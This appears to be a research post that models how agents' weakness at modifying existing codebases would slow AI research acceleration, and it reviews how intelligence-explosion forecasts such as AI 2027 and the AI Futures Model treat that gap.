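A second rewrite would still use the first one's behaviour as its reference, including any mistakes. It could reproduce what the code does, but not the reasons for it unless someone had recorded them. The worry is therefore most serious for design choices that an agent made and nobody recorded, and less serious for code that is merely long or untidy. Bun has used its new code for less than seven months, too short a time to know whether it will be easier or harder to change than the old code.

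## How much would weakness on existing systems slow AI research?

AI research would probably still speed up despite a brownfield gap, but by less than it otherwise could. If the gap is like the one Kwa assumes between high-stakes and low-stakes code, it reduces a lab's pace by 14% to 40%. If brownfield time horizons are an eighth as long as greenfield ones but grow at the same rate, agents reach each level of brownfield skill about 11 months after the same level of greenfield skill. If they grow half as fast, the lag is several years. Nobody has measured the gap, so these figures rest on assumed inputs and are better evidence of which inputs matter than of how large the slowdown would be.

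### When research needs a fixed mix of work

Suppose every research project needs brownfield work and other work in a fixed ratio. Before AI, brownfield work takes a share *b* of the time. AI then makes it *s* times as fast and makes the rest *r* times as fast. A project that used to take one month now takes *b*/*s* + (1 − *b*)/*r* months, so researcher uplift is:

*U* = 1 / (*b*/*s* + (1 − *b*)/*r*)

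Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. The table applies it to illustrative values, with the other work always ten times as fast (*r* = 10).

| Brownfield share (*b*) | Uplift if *s* = 1 | Uplift if *s* = 2 | Uplift if *s* = 5 | Ceiling if *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 20 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
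| 50% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 4 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

If half the work is brownfield and AI doubles the speed of that half, the overall uplift is 3.3x. If AI doesn't speed up brownfield work at all, the overall uplift falls to 1.8x.

Uplift approaches a ceiling of *s*/*b* as the time needed for all the other work falls to zero. In the case where uplift is 3.3, the ceiling is 4. Making the other work a hundred times as fast, instead of ten, would raise uplift only to 3.9. Making brownfield work three times as fast, instead of twice, would raise uplift to 4.6 with the other work still ten times as fast. Halving *b*, as a lab might do by replacing its most tangled systems, raises the ceiling as much as doubling *s*. Anthropic sees its own code-review bottleneck as a sign of Amdahl's law.

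The gap between AI's speedups on brownfield and greenfield work slows research less if other work is also slow. Suppose a quarter of the work is brownfield, a quarter is greenfield, and half is thinking and discussion that AI doesn't speed up. If brownfield work becomes twice as fast and greenfield work ten times as fast, research overall becomes about 1.5 times as fast. Making brownfield work ten times as fast too would raise that only to about 1.8.

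### When people can change what they work on

A lab doesn't have to keep the old mix of work. If new programs become cheap while changes to shared code stay slow, researchers can run more experiments in standalone programs and make fewer deep changes. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If people divide their time as well as possible, uplift is:

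*U* = [*b* · *s*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *b*) · *r*^(*σ* − 1)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

When *σ* is 0, neither kind of work can replace the other, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As *σ* approaches 1, the formula becomes *U* = *s*^*b* · *r*^(1 − *b*), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. The next table again uses illustrative values, with half the work brownfield and the rest ten times as fast.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Uplift if *s* = 1 | Uplift if *s* = 2 | Ceiling if *s* = 2 |
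|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | None |
| 2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | None |

The ceiling rises as substitution gets easier and disappears once *σ* reaches 1. The gap still lowers uplift, which would be 10 in every row without it. A low *σ* is most realistic for changes that other work can't avoid, such as adding a new optimiser to the system that trains the largest models. For early experiments on small models, researchers can often write a new program instead of changing an old one.

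### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Kwa applied the same formula to Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code as before. Kwa assumes that researchers used to split their time equally between the two kinds of work, here coding and everything else, and that AI speeds up only the coding. In the Cobb-Douglas form, uplift is then the square root of eight, or 2.83.

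This result barely depends on *σ*, because Kwa starts from how much code people produce rather than how fast they produce it. If *σ* is 0.5, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. An eightfold rise in output then means that coding became 23 times as fast while its share of their time fell from 50% to 17%, and uplift is 2.75. If *σ* is 2, they spend more of their time coding as it gets faster. The same rise in output then means that coding became only 4.8 times as fast while its share of their time rose to 83%, and uplift is 2.91.

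If half of the work hasn't sped up and every project still needs the same mix, a lab can at most double its output of everything, including code. A strictly fixed mix therefore can't explain the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code count. The rise is evidence that coding can partly replace other research work, provided the extra code is useful. It doesn't show whether new code can replace changes to old code, because the count combines the two.

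Kwa also considers a case where AI speeds up high-stakes code less than low-stakes code. In this version, the two are poor substitutes (*σ* = 0.5), and the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if low-stakes coding became eight times as fast, high-stakes coding would become twice as fast. The first four columns of the table give Kwa's results. The last column applies the same model to an AI that speeds up both kinds of code equally.

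| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Low-stakes speedup | High-stakes speedup | Uplift | Uplift with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Comparing the last two columns shows how much the gap reduces uplift. If coding time was evenly split between high-stakes and low-stakes code before AI, closing the gap would nearly double uplift. Kwa's range of 2.33 to 2.66 is only slightly below 2.83, but that difference understates the gap's effect. Kwa holds total output at eight times its old level, so a smaller speedup on high-stakes code implies a larger one on low-stakes code.

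High-stakes work and brownfield work overlap but aren't the same. Replacing the optimiser in a lab's main training system is both. Writing a new program to control an expensive experiment is high-stakes but greenfield, and fixing an old chart script is brownfield but low-stakes. Kwa's range therefore applies to brownfield work only if brownfield work takes up a similar share of coding time to high-stakes work and gains about as little from AI.

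The cube root is also an assumption, and Denisov-Blanch's early-2025 figures suggest a smaller gap. On simple tasks, AI multiplied output by about 1.35 in new projects and 1.175 in old ones. The second figure is close to the square root of the first, 1.16. If we use a square root instead of the cube root and split coding time evenly, uplift would be 2.7, and closing the gap would raise it to 4.

Kwa's main caveat is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has lengthened by a factor of 1.83, the central estimate, the range for high-stakes code falls to 1.84–2.08. Researchers may also write barely useful programs, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Nate Rush, also at METR, suggests that the real increase in code may be closer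 to 2.5-fold, which would make uplift about 1.6 in the simplest model.

The even split between coding and other work is a guess too. Uplift would be 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3 if it took 70%. With an even split, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22 if AI also sped up the other work by a factor of 1.3.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower estimate of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, but with low confidence.

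### From researcher uplift to research acceleration

Faster researchers still need compute for their experiments. Kwa takes account of this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

*A* = *U*^0.55 · *C*^0.45

Here *A* is research acceleration and *C* is the factor by which compute for experiments increases. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 gives an acceleration of 1.77, and doubling the pace of research takes an uplift of 3.52.

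Because of the exponent on *U*, a brownfield gap reduces acceleration by less than it reduces uplift. In the Amdahl example where half the work is brownfield, losing all of AI's help with that work cuts uplift by 45%, from 3.3 to 1.8, but cuts acceleration by only 28%, from 1.9 to 1.4. In Kwa's high-stakes model, acceleration is 1.6 to 1.7 with the gap and 1.9 to 2.8 without it, so the gap reduces acceleration by 14% to 40%.

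These results are sensitive to the exponent, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A gap that halves uplift would slow research by 19% if the exponent is 0.3 and by 38% if it is 0.7.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why an exponent like this should equal an input's share of spending. If an extra dollar of compute produced more research than an extra dollar of salaries, a lab would move money into compute until the two were equally productive. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an exponent of about 0.33. But this exponent measures the value of adding staff. Redwood Research considers doubling everyone's speed much more useful than doubling the number of people, so the exponent on uplift should be higher.

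Greenblatt's formula also covers only progress in algorithms. Redwood Research attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which continue at the same pace regardless of the uplift. When they are included, an uplift of 2.83 produces a lower acceleration, about 1.5, and a brownfield gap slows progress less.

The more compute limits AI research, the less a lab loses from agents' weakness at brownfield work, because compute puts its own ceiling on acceleration if labour can't easily replace it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI labs to estimate how far labour can replace compute, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* cites an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing.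 If the same value held for AI research, an uplift of 2.83 would still give an acceleration of about 1.7, but an uplift of 100 would give 4.5 instead of 12.6, and no uplift could give more than 6.4.

As a rough check, METR's assessment of Anthropic implies that AI alone makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast (range 1.24 to 2.6). Under Greenblatt's formula, that speedup requires an uplift of about 2.6 (range 1.5 to 5.7). The central figure is close to Kwa's, but the range includes all but one of the uplifts in the high-stakes table, both with and without a gap, so METR's data can't show whether a gap exists.

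### A ceiling or a delay

If AI's speedup on brownfield work keeps growing, the ceiling *s*/*b* rises with it, and the gap causes a delay rather than a fixed limit.

Suppose agents' time horizon is *k* times shorter on brownfield tasks than on greenfield ones, and both horizons double every *T* months. The brownfield horizon needs log₂(*k*) doublings to reach the level of today's greenfield horizon, so it lags by:

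lag = *T* · log₂(*k*)

With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and an illustrative *k* of 8, the brownfield horizon lags by three doublings, or about 11 months. The lag is 3.6 months if *k* is 2 and 18 months if *k* is 32.

*T* is much better known than *k*. If *k* were wrong by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler found time horizons could be, the lag would change by about four months. A 10% error in *T* would change an 11-month lag by only about one month.

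A *k* of 8 is not extreme compared with other differences between software tasks. In March 2026, Redwood Research tentatively put public models' time horizon on easily checked tasks at between a month and several years. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best public models at the time, had a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks. A working month, the low end of Redwood's range, is about 14 times as long. That difference probably comes mostly from feedback, so it isn't an estimate of the brownfield gap.

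Weakness on brownfield work would delay research as a whole by less than the full lag, because the other work isn't late. Suppose AI's speedup on each kind of work grows exponentially at the same rate, with brownfield work 11 months behind. In the Cobb-Douglas form, the delay in reaching any given uplift is the lag times *b*, the brownfield share of the work, or about five and a half months if that share is half. With fixed proportions, the delay is longer, but never longer than the lag itself. It is about six months if half the work is brownfield and the speedups double every year.

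A slower trend on brownfield tasks would matter more than the size of today's gap. Let the brownfield horizon double every *T*′ months, and consider a target that is *n* doublings above today's greenfield horizon. The lag in reaching it is:

lag = *T*′ · (*n* + log₂(*k*)) − *T* · *n*

The table assumes that today's greenfield horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. The targets are a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

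| Gap today (*k*) | Lag with the same trend | Lag at one month, half the rate | Lag at one year, half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gap) | 0 months | 9 months | 22 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 8 | 11 months | 31 months | 44 months |

If agents' time horizons grow at the same rate on existing systems as on new ones, the lag is the same for every target horizon. If they grow more slowly on existing systems, the lag keeps increasing, so agents with no brownfield gap today could still reach a one-year horizon on existing systems almost two years later than on new ones. Growth could be slower because it is hard to train agents to respect hidden constraints, but the FrontierCode scores suggest that the gap may shrink instead.

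If agents never learned to change some essential system, AI could cause a burst of progress that then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues describe this happening to an AI developer that uses its compute for two necessary processes. Suppose each uses half the compute, and agents can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no compute, the developer would only double its overall efficiency, and further gains would require improving the other process. In a note for METR (2026), two of these economists say they don't find the evidence overwhelming for this or any other bottleneck in their models.

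## What do intelligence-explosion forecasts assume about large codebases?

The best-known forecasts of an intelligence explosion no longer treat large codebases as a separate obstacle. In April 2025, the AI 2027 forecast allowed 3 to 11 months for agents to learn to handle large codebases. Later models by the same team combine all coding into one measure, such as how much AI speeds up engineers. If agents turned out to be much worse at brownfield work, most of the predicted dates would probably move by a year or less. They would move by several years only if agents also improved much more slowly on old code than on new code.

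### Engineering complexity in the AI 2027 forecast

The April 2025 forecast predicts when an AI lab will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the lab's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic made one prediction by extending METR's trend in time horizons. They made another with a method called benchmarks-and-gaps, which has four steps:

1. Predict when agents will saturate RE-Bench, a benchmark of research-engineering tasks on which people get up to eight hours. Saturation means a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts. Extending past scores along an S-shaped curve gave a date in 2026.
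2. List what makes real work at a lab harder than RE-Bench, and define a milestone for closing each gap. Each milestone is harder than the one before.
3. Estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress, and add them up.
4. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up research along the way and labs have better models than they release.

The forecast calls the gap in handling large codebases "engineering complexity". At the previous milestone, agents can complete month-long projects that change at most 10,000 lines of code in files totalling up to 20,000 lines. To close the gap, they must handle projects that change more than 20,000 lines in files totalling more than 500,000 lines. They get clear instructions and tests, and must succeed on a wide variety of such projects 80% of the time, at the same cost and speed as a person.

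The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied its own estimates. The table shows the median number of months that each forecaster allowed.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting codebases | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A lab's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
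| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because adding medians doesn't give the median of the total. Engineering complexity makes up 7% of Lifland's sum and 15% of FutureSearch's. It accounts for 8 months of the 32-month difference between the two sums.

Lifland reached three months by treating code size as another kind of time horizon. Between the two milestones, the number of changed lines doubles and the files grow 25-fold. Lifland guessed that together these were like making the task four times as large, or two doublings, which would take six months at three months per doubling. Lifland then halved this to three months, because the size of code that agents can handle should grow faster if nothing else about the task gets harder. Jurkovic agreed.

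FutureSearch thought that such large changes differ in kind from small ones, so the trend might not extend to them. Schwarz, who works there, says that agents might need a new kind of training, with artificial examples of good 20,000-line changes to 500,000-line codebases. Getting that to work could take a long time. FutureSearch was also unsure how much harder it is for an AI system to find and fix bugs that affect 1% of a project than to write a new project of the same length.

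The benchmark data support FutureSearch's doubt. A typical RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines in files totalling 500, so the agent writes or rewrites half the code in those files. At the engineering-complexity milestone, the share can be as low as 4%. Lifland was therefore extrapolating from RE-Bench to tasks in which most of the code already exists.

Events since then support Lifland's position only on codebase size. Bun's rewrite makes it hard to argue that agents can't handle half a million lines of code, but it was one closely supervised project, so it doesn't meet the milestone's requirements for variety and reliability. Bun also had such thorough tests that its rewrite provides little evidence about work without ready feedback.

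Schwarz says the forecasters disagree most about how long agents will take to learn to work from a vague description with no tests supplied. FutureSearch allowed 18.3 months. Schwarz compares this with 4.5 months for the other forecasters, the midpoint between Lifland's six and Jurkovic's three. Developers train agents with ratings or automatic tests, but Schwarz argues that if a task takes a person six months, producing the training data or checking the results might take about as long.

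FutureSearch also noted that agents relied heavily on feedback in RE-Bench, checking their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic replied, in effect, that agents would close much of this gap on the way to earlier milestones, because any large project includes stretches with poor feedback.

Jurkovic had some data on the size of the lag. On METR's messier tasks of under an hour, the best model in early 2025 did about as well as models from 15 months earlier had done on tidier tasks. For longer tasks, the lag was seven months. These figures come from a few models, and messiness includes more than missing feedback, but they are closer to a measurement than most numbers in the forecast.

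The feedback gap matters here because the engineering-complexity milestone leaves out much of what makes old code hard. The milestone supplies thorough tests, so it excludes hidden constraints that no test covers. The forecast's full allowance for brownfield work therefore spans four rows of the table: engineering complexity, feedback, interacting codebases and a lab's own projects. Those rows total 12.1 months for Lifland, 7.6 for Jurkovic and 33.7 for FutureSearch. These totals overstate the allowance, since vague instructions make new software harder to write too.

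After considering factors outside the method, Jurkovic's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033.

### One threshold for all coding

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced this method in December 2025 with the *AI Futures Model*, which predicts when an "Automated Coder" will be able to replace a lab's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend, adjusts it for changes in compute, staff and AI's own contribution, and estimates when agents will reach a horizon long enough to do this work. It then predicts how quickly AI will gain research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.

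A brownfield gap is less of an obstacle to the new milestone. A superhuman coder has to be able to do any coding task, so one persistent weakness could delay it, whereas an Automated Coder only has to be as productive overall as a lab's human coders would be without AI. Agents could qualify while still being poor at changing old systems, provided they were fast enough at everything else and could work around the problem.

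The model has no separate term for the size or age of a codebase, so forecasters can account for these only through the time horizon they require. That is hard to do with one number because, as METR (2026) points out, its tasks are isolated and need no prior knowledge of a codebase.

Lifland's time-horizon forecast from April 2025 includes an allowance for brownfield work. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a six-month horizon on real work, measured by how long the best engineers take, but a ten-year horizon on tasks like METR's. The main reasons for the gap were that METR's tasks come with better feedback and that METR had timed less skilled people who were new to the code. The twentyfold difference is 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at Lifland's 4.5-month doubling time. Only part of that is for brownfield work, and the forecast doesn't separate it from the rest.

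The December model gave much later dates, though not because of existing codebases. With typical settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it automated coding. Updated trends, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute in experiments added roughly a year each.

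Much of that delay soon disappeared. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because time horizons were growing faster than expected, and partly because he cut the required horizon from three years to one after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that cut alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. He was judging the model as a whole, and nobody had measured how it performed on old code.

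By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had come to see the required horizon as a serious weakness, since it was unclear whether any finite horizon was enough. It added two other ways to predict an Automated Coder, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. Coding uplift became the group's preferred measure. In its simplest version, the gain from AI (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. If uplift is *U*₀ today, the gain doubles every *D* months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*\*, the wait is:

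wait = *D* · log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. On these estimates, the target would be reached in 21 months, around May 2028. The current uplift is uncertain. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4.

Uplift suits the brownfield question better than time horizons do because it reflects engineers' real work, including work on old systems. Any slowdown from old code therefore already lowers today's uplift. The full model also has a setting for whether agents remain unable to do a long tail of coding tasks after they can do most others. This setting is the closest the model comes to representing a persistent brownfield gap, but the forecasters infer it from the current growth of uplift rather than estimating it from the tasks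 themselves.

An aggregate trend can still miss a problem that becomes important later. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, makes this point about agents' poor alignment and poor reasoning about evidence. Those weaknesses already reduce uplift, so the trend should include their effect. But if alignment and reasoning about evidence improve more slowly than technical skill, and nothing can substitute for them, uplift will grow more slowly once they become the main limit. The same reasoning applies to hidden constraints in old code.

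Forecasters also differ on whether any such remainder ever disappears. In the December model, the automated share of coding follows a curve that levels off at 105%, so it eventually passes 100% and agents can do all of it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) deliberately makes the more cautious assumption that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. It uses Amdahl's law, under which automating 99% of research makes it at most 100 times as fast. If changes to old systems kept the share at 95%, research would be at most 20 times as fast.

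### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier because they calculated that METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. Less than three months before, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive. In August the group had judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. The 1.7-fold figure was five months ahead of the scenario.

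The update focuses on the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

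They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
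| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least reliable. It comes from the few simulations that matched an outcome that had a very low probability in the model, so it depends heavily on whatever unusual settings those simulations share. The date becomes later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. The forecasters looked for reasons the model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusions.

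None of these methods treats old code separately. The estimates based on staff reports and automated tasks at least include it, because they describe work at a real lab. But extrapolating the trend in automated tasks to full automation assumes the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as recent ones. If engineers have given agents the safest work first, the last tasks will include the riskiest changes to shared systems.

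### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation, a more demanding milestone than automating AI research, is 2040. Patel's summary of the debate identifies two main disagreements, over the probability of an intelligence explosion and over how well future AI systems will treat people, and neither concerns existing software.

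Patel's own objection is closer to the brownfield gap. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls arguing for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Having to relearn a codebase for each task is one example. But Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, so this obstacle doesn't necessarily imply a long delay.

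In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position in between, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz would still be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Mowshowitz is cautious mainly because past observations are noisy, and small errors in an accelerating trend can shift the date a great deal. The argument doesn't depend on which tasks are difficult for agents.

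Some sceptics point to the difference between AI performance on benchmarks and on work inside labs, and existing code is a plausible cause of it. Naam finds that this difference is growing. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. The original AI 2027 scenario had horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work.

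Earlier in 2026, by contrast, Redwood Research estimated that agents' horizons were only two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies than on METR's tasks, and that the gap wasn't growing rapidly. Redwood's figure is for 50% success and is partly a judgment, while Naam compares internal data with extrapolated benchmark horizons at 80% success. A lab's messy tasks may reduce agents' reliability more than their chance of succeeding at all, which could explain some of the disagreement but probably not a tenfold difference.

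If old code caused the whole shortfall, the lag would be four to six months on Redwood's figures, at METR's latest doubling time, and about a year and a half on Naam's ratios of 33 and 41. Old code is only one of the likely causes, so the lag from it alone should be shorter. A growing difference would be more worrying, because the lag would grow with it.

One forecast does distinguish greenfield projects from a lab's other engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, describes what would have to happen for Anthropic's prediction to come true. In that timeline, agents can usually complete huge, easily checked greenfield projects, such as rewriting the Rust compiler in C, by October or November 2026, and they fully automate research engineering in December. That leaves only a month or two to fix the agents' remaining weaknesses, presumably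 including difficulty with old code.

Redwood gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because the prediction required progress far above trend. Redwood expected a 16-hour horizon on METR-style tasks by the end of 2026. Public models have since reached 27 hours on harder tasks, so its 6% estimate is out of date. But a month or two still looks short for the last step, since Anthropic judged in September that its best model remained well below its own engineers.

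### How far a large gap would move the dates

Suppose agents' time horizons are eight times shorter on old systems than on new ones, and a forecaster hasn't allowed for this. The effect on the forecast depends on what the forecaster extrapolated.

In the April 2025 forecast, using FutureSearch's figure for engineering complexity would add eight months to Lifland's estimate. Using FutureSearch's figures for all four rows related to brownfield work would add about 22 months. Both increases are measured at the 2024 pace of progress, so the calendar delay would be shorter. FutureSearch's own date would move less because it already includes a large allowance.

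In the time-horizon version of the AI Futures Model, an eightfold gap multiplies the required horizon by eight. That adds three doublings, or about a year at Kokotajlo's rate of four months per doubling. The delay is shorter if doublings speed up, as the forecasters expect.

The uplift version is less sensitive. In a lab where half of the coding is brownfield work that new code can't replace, overall uplift is 2, as Kokotajlo estimated, if AI makes that half 1.33 times as fast and the rest four times as fast. The two cases below use growth rates for these gains that match Kokotajlo's current five-month doubling time for the total. If both gains double equally fast, uplift reaches 20 after about 18 months, slightly sooner than the 21 months from the simple formula. If the brownfield gain doubles half as fast as the other, it takes about 27 months. Slower brownfield progress adds only about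 six months to the simple formula's estimate because the current trend already reflects it. The delay would be much longer if progress on brownfield work stalled.

The November dates could move by more. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be able to replace the coding staff, so it can't leave work on the research stack to people. If the 11-month lag from an eightfold gap applied in full, a date of September 2027 would become August 2028. That delay is probably too long, since the measured acceleration happened despite whatever gap exists. If horizons also grew half as fast on old systems, the earlier lag formula would put the date in 2030 for month-long tasks and 2031 for year-long ones. Faster research would shorten those delays too, but a forecast of 2027 would clearly be wrong.

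Erdil's median would hardly change, because a year is a small part of the wait until 2040. So a brownfield gap of this size can't by itself justify a forecast that late. Justifying one would take a weakness that agents make little progress on for a decade, and none of these forecasters argues that old code is such a weakness.
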